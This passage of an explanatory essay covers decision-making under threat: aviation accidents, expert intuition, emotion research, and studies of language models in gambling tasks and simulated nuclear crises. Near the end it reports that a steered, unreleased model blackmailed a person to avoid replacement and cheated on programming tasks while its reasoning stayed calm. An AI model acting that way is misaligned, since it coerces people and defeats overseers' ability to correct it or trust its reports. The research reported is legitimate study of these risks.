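Sullenberger thought he had kept to a safe speed, but for most of the descent he flew at or slightly below the lowest recommended speed, and in the last 200 feet he was 15 to 19 knots below it. The NTSB attributes this partly to stress and a heavy workload, which narrow attention. In the last 50 feet he pulled the control stick all the way back, and the aircraft's software kept it from stalling.

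The same software weakened his command to raise the nose, although the wing was still about 3.5 degrees short of the maximum angle, and this made it harder for him to soften the impact. The aircraft was also designed to give alarms about nearby ground priority over the spoken low-speed warning, which may have hidden the problem from him. The ditching deserves its reputation as a feat of human judgment because of his choice of where to land. But even as an expert, he made a mistake in controlling the speed under stress, and the software kept it from becoming a disaster.

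### Whether the aircraft could have reached a runway

Investigators later asked pilots to try to reach an airport in a simulator. The pilots knew exactly what was going to happen. In eight of 15 usable runs (53%), they landed at an airport by turning towards it immediately. They succeeded in five of seven attempts on one LaGuardia runway, two of six on another, and one of two at Teterboro.

A pilot who turns immediately has no time to work out what has happened, so investigators made one run with a 35-second delay. It failed, but a single failure is weak evidence, since it would happen half the time even if the chance of success were still 50%. The checklist's figures are better evidence of what a delay does. They give an average descent of 1,600 feet a minute and a glide of up to 2.5 miles per 1,000 feet, so a 35-second delay uses up about 930 feet, or up to 2.3 miles of glide, while the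 aircraft flies further from the runway.

If falling short of the runway would have killed everyone on board, trying to reach it would have saved more passengers on average only if the chance of success exceeded the share of people likely to survive a ditching. That chance was only about half for pilots who had been briefed and turned at once, and must have been lower for a crew that needed time to think. A crash in the city could also have killed people on the ground.

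The good outcome doesn't prove the choice was safe. The water was 41°F (5°C), and the first ferry arrived about three minutes after the ditching. The NTSB thinks some people would probably have drowned if no boats had been nearby.

### Flight 447

In the early hours of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings collapsed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers left the mode that prevents a stall. The sequence below is from the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). (The BEA is France's air-accident investigation agency.)

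| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | One co-pilot takes the controls and soon pulls the nose up |
| 5 | The stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 | The speed on the left display becomes correct again |
| 46 | The stall warning returns and stays on; the pilot flying applies full thrust and pulls the nose up |
| 97 | The captain returns |
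| About 100 | The stall warning stops, although the aircraft is in a deep stall |
| About 132 | The pilot pushes the nose down, and the warning soon starts again |
| 263 | The aircraft hits the sea |

All 228 people on board died.

Lowering the nose gets an aircraft out of a stall. The pilot nearly avoided the stall, because his colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose somewhat, but began pulling up again when the continuous warning started. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and then fell at around 10,000 feet a minute.

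The stall warning became misleading because the computers treated measured speeds below 60 knots as invalid and silenced it. Pushing the nose down made the speeds valid again, which brought the warning back. Anyone judging their actions by whether the warning sounded would have concluded that pulling up helped and pushing down made things worse.

### What the investigators said about surprise

The BEA calls the co-pilots' surprise a normal reaction for any crew. It attributes the first excessive pull on the stick to the startle effect, "emotional shock", and a lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude. But it says surprise less easily explains why the pilot kept pulling. It suggests, among other explanations, that he may have been absorbed in keeping the wings level, that he may have been acting on an earlier wish to climb, and that he may have had too much to take in at once.

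He may also have recognised the wrong problem. In a stall the airflow shakes the aircraft, and he might have taken the shaking and noise for signs of flying too fast. That would explain why he reduced the thrust at one point and tried to extend the speed brakes. At other moments he combined full thrust with a raised nose, much as pilots learned to do for a stall near the ground. If the investigators are right, he was matching a new situation to the wrong familiar ones. They had to infer this from recordings because they couldn't ask him what he had been thinking.

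All three pilots had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–09 training season, but the exercise didn't produce the stream of error messages that appeared on the night of the accident. The co-pilots had practised stalls only at low altitude, and they knew each time that a stall was coming. The BEA thinks that a better grasp of the physics of high-altitude flight could have helped them considerably. But Air France's manual covered the subject in 38 pages, so they either hadn't absorbed it or couldn't use it in time.

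A simple program that held the last pitch and thrust would probably have kept the aircraft flying until the speed readings recovered, without understanding anything. The BEA found that in similar incidents, a brief stall warning did not mean danger as long as speed, pitch and thrust stayed the same. But the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the aircraft when they knew least about what was wrong.

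Novelty alone doesn't explain why one crew succeeded and the other failed. A bird strike that disables both engines is very rare, while other crews had already dealt with blocked speed probes, and Air France had told its pilots about some of those incidents. But Sullenberger saw the birds and knew within seconds that both engines were failing. The Air France crew saw the autopilot disconnect and received messages listing the consequences of the fault, but none that identified its cause.

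### The same emergency with and without warning

Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, worked with two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, to find out whether fatal failures to use trained skills were rare exceptions (*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?*, 2015). In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), they tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots faced stalls, sudden wind changes near the ground and engine failures on take-off, in both familiar training versions and less predictable ones.

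In the familiar versions of the events, the pilots responded appropriately and in much the same way. When the events came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely. Casner and colleagues concluded that training may teach memorised responses that transfer poorly to other situations.

In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Annemarie Landman and colleagues had 20 airline pilots recover from a stall in a simulator, once when they expected it and once when it surprised them. The pilots had more trouble following the recovery procedure when surprised.

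These results look like a distribution shift. In a normal training session, pilots know from the timetable what is about to happen, so they can do well without learning to diagnose the problem. The timetable is a shortcut, like the grass behind the cows, and it isn't available in a real emergency.

Both samples were small. The pilots also knew they couldn't die, so real fear might have a larger effect. A pilot who expects a stall is calmer and already has the diagnosis, so the experiments can't fully separate the shock of an event from the extra work of identifying it. There is some simulator evidence that unpredictable and varied practice improves pilots' handling of a later unexpected event without making them less surprised. This suggests that at least part of the problem is diagnosis, which airlines can train.

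### How fire commanders decide

The best-known account of expert decisions under pressure comes from firefighting. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire commanders with an average of 23 years' experience. The commanders described difficult incidents in detail, and the researchers identified 156 points at which they could have acted differently. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1986), the researchers reported that at more than 80% of these points, the commander had recognised a typical situation and known what usually worked. They found signs that commanders had compared options at fewer than 12% of the points, although Klein had expected them to compare at least two at a time.

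Klein called this a recognition-primed decision and later described it in these steps:

1. The commander recognises the situation as an example of a familiar kind. This tells him which signs matter, what should happen next, what he can hope to achieve and what action is usual.
2. He watches whether events match his expectations. If they don't, he looks for more information and reconsiders what kind of situation it is.
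3. He imagines carrying out the usual action in this particular place.
4. If he foresees no serious problem, he acts. If he foresees one, he changes the plan, and if he can't fix it, he considers the next most usual action.

He takes the first plan that seems good enough, which saves time when a fire is growing.

One of Klein's examples is a rescue on a motorway overpass. A semiconscious woman had fallen onto the metal supports of a sign below the road, and the officer in charge had to lift her off. He imagined using two kinds of rescue harness and rejected both, because he couldn't see a safe way to fasten them on her. Then he thought of a ladder belt, which firefighters wear when working on ladders. He pictured his crew buckling it around her and lifting her by a rope, saw no problem, and gave the order. But the belt was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and the woman, who was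 slim and wearing a thin sweater, slipped out of it. A firefighter on a ladder below caught her.

The officer had tested three plans using a model of the situation. He correctly saw problems with two of them but misjudged the third because his model left out the size of the belt.

The figure of more than 80% counts decisions that relied on recognition, whether or not they turned out well. It also depends on the commanders' memories of their thinking, and people often remember making a choice more neatly than they made it. More importantly, the fires weren't as new to the commanders as they would be to a bystander. An emergency can be dangerous without being very unfamiliar to an expert who recognises most of it as typical.

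### When intuition deserves trust

Klein admired expert intuition, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was famous for documenting its errors. They spent several years trying to work out where they disagreed, and found in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they agreed on most of it. They concluded that intuition is trustworthy only when two conditions hold:

- **A regular environment:** the signs that a person can observe have a stable connection with what happens next, or with the results of possible actions.
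- **A chance to learn it:** the person has had long practice and prompt, clear feedback.

House fires largely meet these conditions because they follow physical laws and commanders soon see the results of their orders. Long-range political forecasting doesn't, even for forecasters with decades of experience. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgment is sound, because people who haven't learned any real skill can feel just as sure.

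Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. In one story, a doctor in the early 20th century seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would get typhoid. He felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between, so he was infecting them himself.

A truly new emergency fails the second condition because nobody has practised it. Suppose a certain sign is right in 70% of emergencies of some type. A person who has seen one such emergency has a 30% chance of having learned the wrong lesson. After 11, the chance that the sign was wrong in most of them is about 8%. A person facing their first has no experience by which to judge the sign, even if they have a strong hunch.

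A new emergency can also fail the first condition. Intuition relies on connections between signs and outcomes that held in earlier cases, and an emergency may be new because those connections no longer hold. Years of normal flying had taught the pilots of flight 447 to trust the airspeed display and the stall warning, but the display stopped showing the correct airspeed and the warning stopped sounding when the stall deepened.

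The laws of flight still applied, though, so lowering the nose would have reduced the wing's angle to the air whatever the warning did. A person who reasons from those laws can get the right answer when intuition has no experience to draw on, and this is the strongest support these cases give to the claim about wider knowledge. But reasoning takes time, and the Air France co-pilots had 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the start of the sustained stall warning, with an alarm sounding for most of that time.

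Most emergencies are partly familiar. Sullenberger was used to gliding, judging distance and levelling off before touchdown, though not over a river without engines. His intuition could be trustworthy about how the aircraft was sinking but not about how it would behave on water.

### Noticing that a pattern doesn't fit

Defenders of expert judgment reply that, in Klein's account, experts do more than recognize familiar situations. They also run through an action in their minds before taking it, and they notice when events don't match their expectations. A system that only returned the nearest familiar answer would do neither of these things.

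Klein's best example is a lieutenant who led his crew into a house to fight what looked like a small kitchen fire. They sprayed it with water, but the fire didn't respond as it should have. The living room was also hotter than such a fire could explain, and strangely quiet. The lieutenant didn't know what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. The lieutenant later credited a sixth sense, but Klein thought he had reacted because the fire had violated too many of his expectations.

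This is a good reason to think that experts do more than look up old cases, and Sullenberger's change of plan fits it too. But stories like the lieutenant's are as poor a sample as the famous false alarms, because nobody has counted the commanders who felt no unease and stayed inside.

Noticing a mismatch also doesn't reveal what is wrong. The lieutenant didn't need to know, because leaving the house was safe under almost any explanation. The co-pilots on flight 447 also noticed that something was badly wrong, and one said he had no control of the aircraft, but they had no similarly safe option. Lowering the nose was necessary if the aircraft had stalled, but would have made things worse if it was flying too fast.

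People can also miss a mismatch that is in front of them. The crew of the Vincennes had figures showing that the aircraft was climbing but still reported that it was descending. An expert's sense that something doesn't fit therefore helps most when the expert is calm enough to notice it and has a safe action to fall back on. Airlines and fire services can decide in advance what to do when nobody knows what is happening, such as holding a known pitch and thrust or getting the crew out of the building.

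## What emotion adds to decisions under threat

The lieutenant who ordered his crew out of the burning house felt that something was wrong before he could explain it. The neurologist Antonio Damasio has argued since the 1990s that feelings like this are a normal part of good decisions, and that people who lose them choose badly even when they know the facts. His theory is the best-known scientific case that emotion improves human choices, and much of the evidence for it comes from a card game.

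### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. They did well on intelligence tests but made ruinous decisions about money, work and friends. He proposed that they lacked somatic markers, which are bodily reactions that a person has learned to connect with particular outcomes. On his account, a marker works like this:

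1. A choice turns out badly, and the person's heart races or palms sweat.
2. The brain stores a link between the situation and that reaction.
3. When a similar choice comes up, the reaction returns before the person acts.
4. An unpleasant reaction works as an alarm, and a pleasant one as an incentive.

The person may experience the reaction as a gut feeling or not notice it. The brain can also represent the reaction directly, without the body producing it.

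The third step complicates the contrast between human feeling and machine pattern recognition. As *Unconscious knowledge* explains, a situation like the original one triggers the marker, so the marker is itself a response to similarity. Other theories of fear also rely on similarity to past experience. In Scientific American's *On the Nature of Fear*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that the brain constructs fear from past experiences that resemble the present. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux describes conscious fear as the completion of a pattern built up over a lifetime. If they are right, someone facing a truly new danger may feel nothing useful, or a fear that belongs to a different situation.

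### Four decks of cards

Damasio's colleague Antoine Bechara and others designed the Iowa Gambling Task to test such patients. A player gets a loan of $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, choosing each time from one of four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. The player doesn't know how large the penalties are, how often they come or when the game will end. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* lists the original payoffs, which for the first ten cards of each deck are:

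| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $150, $300, $200, $250 and $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | $1,250 once | −$250 |
| C | $50 | $50 five times | +$250 |
| D | $50 | $250 once | +$250 |

The expected value of a card is its gain minus the average penalty. For decks B and D, where one card in ten carries a penalty:

Deck B: 100 − (1/10) × 1,250 = −$25

Deck D: 50 − (1/10) × 250 = +$25

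At those rates, a player who took all 100 cards from the bad decks would lose $2,500, which is more than the loan.

The bad decks look better at first. Deck B's penalty doesn't come until about the ninth card, when the player is already $800 ahead. Even if each card had a random 1 in 10 chance of carrying the penalty, a player would have a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of seeing none in the first eight cards. Rare disasters are hard to learn about from experience, and most real ones are much rarer than 1 in 10.

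In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues compared ten healthy players with six patients. They measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, and stopped the game at intervals to ask what the players knew. Both groups reacted after they won or lost. The healthy players also began to sweat in the few seconds before they chose from a bad deck, and began to prefer the good decks before they could say which were good. The patients never developed the early reaction and kept choosing the bad decks.

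Some of the healthy players never worked out how the game was arranged but still chose well, while some patients worked it out and still chose badly. Bechara and colleagues concluded that knowledge may not be enough without emotional signals. If that is right, a machine with a perfect model of a danger could still respond badly to it because it lacked those signals.

### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004) made the first serious challenge in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*. They suspected that healthy players knew more than they had told Bechara's team, who had asked them only to tell all they knew about the game and how they felt about it. People often leave out things they aren't sure of when they answer questions like that. So Maia and McClelland gave 20 students a detailed questionnaire every ten cards, starting after the 20th. The students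 rated each deck, estimated its average result and named the deck they would pick if they could use only one from then on. Another 20 students answered the original questions, and their results matched the earlier study.

From the first questionnaire on, most students could identify a deck that had done well in their own experience so far. They were more likely to know which decks were good than to choose them. Maia and McClelland (2005) later added that by the 50th card, at least 80% knew that the $50 decks were the good ones. Bechara's team had reported that hunches first appeared at about that point.

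The sweating may track how much is at stake and not, as Bechara's team thought, whether the choice is bad. When Tomb and colleagues changed the game so that the good decks had the largest wins and losses, players sweated more before choosing from the good decks, and chose them anyway. Bechara and Damasio replied that a pleasant marker could also make people sweat. That is possible, but then a player couldn't tell from the sweating alone whether to take the card or avoid it. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, did not find the early reaction. Their players chose well, and most had some knowledge of the decks by about the 20th card, but they sweated no differently before choosing from good decks than from bad ones.

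In their reply, *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) argue that none of this affects the main point. The hypothesis concerns whether people need an emotional signal, and that signal could be useful even to someone who consciously knows which decks are bad. They point again to the patients who knew which decks were bad and still chose badly.

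This is a fair answer about the healthy players, but the patients' choices have a rival explanation. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start. Patients with the same kind of brain damage then played about as well as healthy people. If they needed somatic markers to choose well, they should have failed this version too. They seem to have had trouble giving up a choice that had paid off earlier. In a simpler experiment by Edmund Rolls and colleagues, patients with damage in a nearby area learned to touch one pattern on a screen and not another. When the experimenters swapped the rewards, the patients could say that the rule had changed but kept touching the original pattern.

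Giving up a successful habit is important in an emergency, since a new danger often begins when something that always worked stops working. Bechara and colleagues think that the signal to stop is emotional. Maia and McClelland reply that the damaged region connects directly to the striatum, a deeper part of the brain that helps to select actions, so the signal needn't pass through the body. They claim to have shown that the evidence doesn't require the hypothesis, not that the hypothesis is false. Judging by the patients alone, that seems right, because they show that knowledge can fail to guide action but not that missing emotion is the reason.

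### When patients with impaired emotion do better

Damasio himself tells a story in which the lack of fear helped. One of his patients drove to an appointment on icy roads. The driver ahead of him skidded, panicked, braked and slid into a ditch. The patient calmly drove over the same patch of ice without braking. The next day, Damasio offered him two dates for his next visit, and the patient spent most of half an hour listing reasons for and against each.

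Baba Shiv and colleagues, including Bechara and Damasio, tested this effect of emotion in 2005. They gave each participant $20 and 20 chances to either keep $1 or bet it on a coin toss. Participants who bet lost the dollar if they lost the toss and got back $2.50 if they won. A $1 bet returned $1.25 on average, so it was better to bet every time, and doing so carried only a 13% chance of finishing with less than $20.

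| Group | Rounds in which they bet | Average final amount |
|---|---|---|
| 15 patients with damage to emotional areas | 83.7% | $25.70 |
| 19 healthy people | 57.6% | $22.80 |
| 7 patients with damage elsewhere | 60.7% | $20.07 |

The share of rounds in which people bet is a better measure than their earnings, because luck affected the earnings. Betting in 83.7% of rounds should yield about $24.20 on average, so the first group was somewhat lucky and the third was unlucky. The biggest difference came after a lost bet, when healthy people bet again about 40% of the time and the patients with impaired emotion did so about 85% of the time.

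A single habit could explain much of the results of both experiments. Someone who is barely discouraged by losses will do well when the risks are worth taking, as with the coin, and badly when they aren't, as with decks A and B. In that case, each experiment shows whether caution after a loss suits that particular game, not whether emotion improves decisions in general.

### A woman without fear of snakes

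The patient S.M. provides better evidence that fear protects people. A rare genetic disease destroyed her amygdala, a small structure that helps to detect threats, on both sides of the brain. Justin Feinstein and colleagues reported in 2011 that she said she hated snakes and spiders, but in a pet shop she held a snake for several minutes and repeatedly asked to touch larger, more dangerous ones. Horror films and a haunted house didn't frighten her, though she could feel other emotions.

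S.M.'s life has been dangerous. A man once held a knife to her throat in a park at night, and she walked past the same park the next day. Her case comes close to testing the claim about emotion, because she knew what knives and snakes can do but felt no fear, and she protected herself less well. But she is one person, and she lived in an area with a lot of crime, so we can't attribute all the threats she faced to her lack of fear.

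She can still feel fear, however. In 2013 Feinstein and colleagues had her inhale air high in carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation, and she panicked. Ralph Adolphs, who has studied her for many years, argues in Scientific American that there are several kinds of fear, which depend on different brain circuits and suit different threats.

### When fear helps and when it harms

"Risk as Feelings" (2001), by George Loewenstein and colleagues, argues that people judge a risk both by estimating how likely and how bad an outcome is and by what they feel at the moment of choosing. When the two conflict, people often follow the feeling. Feelings can mislead because they respond strongly to how vivid and close a danger is, but weakly to how probable it is.

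Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee measured that weakness the same year. They asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of an imagined loss. The typical answers were:

| Outcome to avoid | At a 1% chance | At a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the chance is 99 times as high, as in the last column, people would pay 18 times as much to avoid losing the money but only 1.4 times as much to avoid the shock. Someone who treated an attack warning the way these people treated the shock would react to the thought of missiles but hardly at all to evidence about whether they were real.

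That insensitivity can be an advantage when false alarms do little harm. In Scientific American, the neuroscientist Kay Tye gives the example of a deer that hears a twig snap. It may do best to freeze if the predator is far away, to run if the predator has probably seen it, and to fight if the predator attacks. How sure it should be before it runs depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, as it did for the officer deciding whether to report an attack. If being eaten is 1,000 times as bad as a wasted sprint, the deer should run whenever the chance of a predator is above about 0.1%, even though nearly all its sprints could be wasted.

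Readiness to act on slight evidence keeps the deer alive, but for the officer a false alarm may be the worse mistake, and the same readiness would then be disastrous. Fear also favours fast, simple actions such as running away. It is less suited to reading a small screen, as the Vincennes crew had to do, or working out why an airspeed display has failed, as the startled pilots of flight 447 had to do.

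The attacks of 11 September 2001 put Americans in a new situation, and in the following months many drove instead of flying because they were afraid. Driving is more dangerous per mile, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that the switch caused about 1,500 extra road deaths in a year. His figure is approximate because it depends on an estimate of how many people would have died otherwise.

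In the same period, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to the ideal test, which would give people the same facts but different feelings. They used news reports and writing exercises to make some of nearly 1,000 Americans more fearful and others angrier. The fearful group gave higher estimates of the risk of terrorism and planned more precautions. On average, participants thought they had about a 20% chance of being hurt in a terrorist attack within a year, which was far too high. The angry group was therefore closer to the truth, but only because anger happened to lower its estimates.

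The argument about nuclear weapons relies on horror and pity as much as on fear, but there is less evidence about horror and pity. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The patients were more willing than other people to say that they would directly kill one person to save several. This fits the idea that horror at killing restrains people, though the patients were only answering questions about imaginary people. Whether the restraint is good depends on the case.

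### Language models play the card game

If good play in the Iowa Gambling Task required bodily feelings, language models should do badly at it. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, a version of this task along with a betting task and a card-sorting task. They compared the models with 360 people, mostly students, with 120 people on each task.

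All five language models beat the people at the gambling task, finding the good decks sooner and sticking to them more consistently. When the researchers fitted a mathematical model of learning to the choices, four of the five appeared to react more strongly to losses than people did. So a system without a body can learn to avoid the bad decks and can behave as if it disliked losing.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The task is famous, so the models may have recognised it even though Li and colleagues reworded it and changed the payoffs. Each prompt also listed the earlier choices and results, whereas people had to remember them. The result doesn't show that people can do without emotion, because two systems can solve the same problem in different ways.

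In the more revealing betting task, players saw ten red and blue boxes, one of which hid a coin. They chose a colour and bet between 5% and 95% of their points on it. The models nearly always picked the more common colour, while people often didn't when the split was close to even. But people adjusted their bets to the odds more than the models did, betting about 25% when the split was 6 to 4 and much more when it was 9 to 1. Two of the models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, bet about 90% whatever the odds and got the highest scores.

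High bets maximise the average score, but they would be reckless in a longer game with poor odds. Suppose a player starts with 1,000 points, plays ten rounds at 6 to 4 and wins exactly six of them:

- **Betting 25% each time:** 1,000 × 1.25⁶ × 0.75⁴ ≈ 1,207 points
- **Betting 95% each time:** 1,000 × 1.95⁶ × 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.3 points

The second strategy still has the higher average, about 5,700 points against 1,600, because a few very lucky players win enormous sums. Someone who can play many separate games might reasonably prefer it, but someone who gets only one game and can't recover from ruin should prefer the smaller bets. On that view, human caution at poor odds looks sensible, and fear of losing may produce it. The experiment didn't measure feelings, though, and a designer could give a machine the same caution by telling it to avoid ruin.

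In the card-sorting task, players had to discover a rule for matching cards, such as by colour or shape, and notice when it changed without warning. Four of the models did better than people, and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well. People's errors were mostly random, but most of the models' errors came from applying the old rule after it had changed, which is the kind of error that matters in a new situation. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so later models may behave differently.

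### Emotion-like states inside a model

The argument about machines usually rests on the assumption that they have nothing like emotion. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes an attempt to check this. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They then fed the stories back to the model and recorded the pattern of internal activity associated with each emotion.

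The patterns responded to more than emotional words. In one test, a user told the model they had taken a painkiller and asked for advice. The researchers changed only the dose. As it rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" pattern became stronger and the "calm" pattern became weaker.

To find out whether the patterns affected behaviour, the researchers changed them directly, a method known as steering. In its simplest form, steering replaces the model's internal activity h with

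h′ = h + αv

where v is the pattern for an emotion and α sets how strongly to add it. A negative α weakens the pattern. If the model then behaves differently in the same situation, the pattern has some causal influence, and doesn't merely accompany the behaviour.

The researchers tried this on an early, unreleased version of the model in fictional scenarios where it was about to be replaced and had a chance to blackmail the person responsible. Without steering, the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of trials. Strengthening "desperate" raised the rate, and strengthening "calm" lowered it. The same changes had similar effects on how often the model cheated at programming tasks it couldn't solve honestly. Anthropic says the released version rarely resorts to blackmail.

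Other emotions had more complicated effects. Weakening "nervous" made blackmail more common, as if the model had lost some of its hesitation. A moderate increase in "anger" also made it more common, but with a large increase the model revealed the secret to the whole company and so lost its leverage. As with people, we can't say that emotion in general makes the model's choices better or worse.

Anthropic was studying its own model, and artificially strong patterns may have effects that wouldn't occur in normal use. Still, the results suggest that lacking a body doesn't necessarily make a language model free of panic. It learned from human writing, in which people do drastic things when they are desperate. Its tone may not reveal the problem, since steering it towards "desperate" sometimes led it to cheat while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

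### Fear that works and fear that is felt

None of this shows whether Claude feels anything, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it does. In Scientific American, Adolphs separates the functional state of fear, which is whatever explains the effects of a threat on an animal's thinking and behaviour, from the feeling of fear, which is the conscious experience. He has no firm view about how the two are related, but thinks scientists should distinguish between them, partly so that they can study fear in animals that can't describe what they feel.

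He lists several properties that distinguish emotional states from reflexes, including that they vary in strength, apply across many situations, and persist. By this standard, the patterns in Claude work partly like emotions. They vary in strength, since "afraid" grew with the dose, and they apply across situations, since "desperate" affected both blackmail and programming. They are less clearly persistent, because Anthropic found that they mostly track the emotion relevant to what the model is writing at that moment, not a lasting mood.

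LeDoux reserves the word "fear" for the conscious experience, so he would not use it for the functional state, even in humans. He points to people with blindsight, whose brain damage leaves them unaware of things in front of their eyes. They can respond physically to a threat without reporting that they saw it or felt afraid.

The claim that people and machines will act differently in danger depends only on the functional state. If something inside a machine grows stronger as danger increases, and changes the machine's choices as fear changes a person's, the machine will act as a frightened person would, whether or not it feels afraid. A machine whose terror had no effect on its behavior would act just like a machine that felt nothing.

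Michael Fanselow, another of the neuroscientists in Scientific American, believes that every feeling of fear changes behaviour in some way. Even if he is right about people, to predict what a machine will do we would need to know only whether something in it has the same effect. The feeling matters for other questions, such as whether the machine can suffer, or whether it showed mercy when it held its fire.

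## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Language models can't be tested in real nuclear crises, so researchers simulate crises and record what the models choose. In the best-known recent study, at least one side reached the level of nuclear use in 95% of the games. A much larger study six months later, which included one of the same models, found nuclear use in fewer than 2% of answers about escalation. These results are easier to reconcile than they seem if one compares what each study counted and what its rules rewarded.

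### Experts and models in a crisis over Taiwan

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared language models with human experts. They recruited 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a fictional crisis in which Chinese militia boats gathered around an American carrier group near Taiwan. In the first move, the teams set rules for opening fire and for using a new AI weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and killed Chinese militia members, and the teams had to decide what to do next.

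The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o the same material and told each model to simulate a whole team, including its discussion. None of the 21 possible actions was nuclear. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the human teams did. GPT-4 did so for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9.

"About as often" means only that the difference wasn't statistically significant. If half of 48 teams choose an action, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so a fairly large difference could go unnoticed. The disagreements are more informative, and the models didn't always choose the more violent option. All three were more likely than people to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon select targets.

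Instructions sometimes had odd effects. The briefing gave the teams three priorities: protecting American lives, limiting damage to the carrier group and avoiding escalation. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included these priorities than when it didn't.

In the most revealing test, the researchers described everyone on a team as a strict pacifist, or everyone as an aggressive sociopath, and found no significant difference in what any of the models chose. This is a failure of understanding in the sense used here, because a team's character affects what it will do. The simulated discussions were also unconvincing because the players hardly ever disagreed. But these models are several generations old, so the study is better evidence about how to test models than about what current ones would do.

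### Twenty-one games between nuclear powers

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself. On every turn, a model did three things:

1. It assessed the situation, its opponent and its own judgment.
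2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could be different.

Both sides chose at the same time from a ladder of 30 options. Eight were concessions, one was a return to the starting positions, 11 ranged from diplomatic protests to all-out conventional war, and ten were nuclear. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the numbers the game used to score them.

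Payne reports results as percentages of games. Each model made 14 appearances, counting both sides when it played itself, so the percentages correspond to these counts:

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Limited nuclear use or above | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Threat to destroy cities or above | 9 | 4 | 5 |
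| All-out nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The second row slightly overstates the use of nuclear weapons. A threat to destroy cities ranks above a limited strike, so a model that made such a threat without firing a nuclear weapon would still count. This seems to have been rare, since Payne mentions only three such threats.

Threats seldom worked. After a nuclear action of any kind, including mere signalling, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time.

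### Who chose all-out war

The last row needs careful reading because GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. The game included random accidents, which represented miscommunication or technical failure. When a model chose a nuclear action, the game had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three rungs higher, depending on how risky the model had judged the situation. GPT-5.2 once chose a final warning, one rung below all-out war, and once chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes, three rungs below it. Accidents turned both choices into all-out war.

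Payne explains clearly in his main text that GPT-5.2 reached all-out war only by accident, but some of his footnotes say that it "chose" all-out war. Any headline that says the same is mistaken. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once.

Claude's zero is also partly due to luck. Claude chose the threat to destroy cities, two rungs below the top, ten times. If an accident was equally likely to add one, two or three rungs, two-thirds of accidents at that level would have led to all-out war. Over the ten choices, the chance of at least one accident leading to all-out war was between 29% and 65%, depending on the risk ratings. The bottom row is therefore a poor measure of how the models differ.

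GPT-5.2's choices are still dangerous. A campaign of tactical nuclear strikes would kill many people even if nothing went wrong, and a leader who keeps choosing actions near the top of the escalation ladder is accepting the risk of an accident. But a safety test should record whether a model attacks cities or stops short of doing so.

### The effect of a deadline

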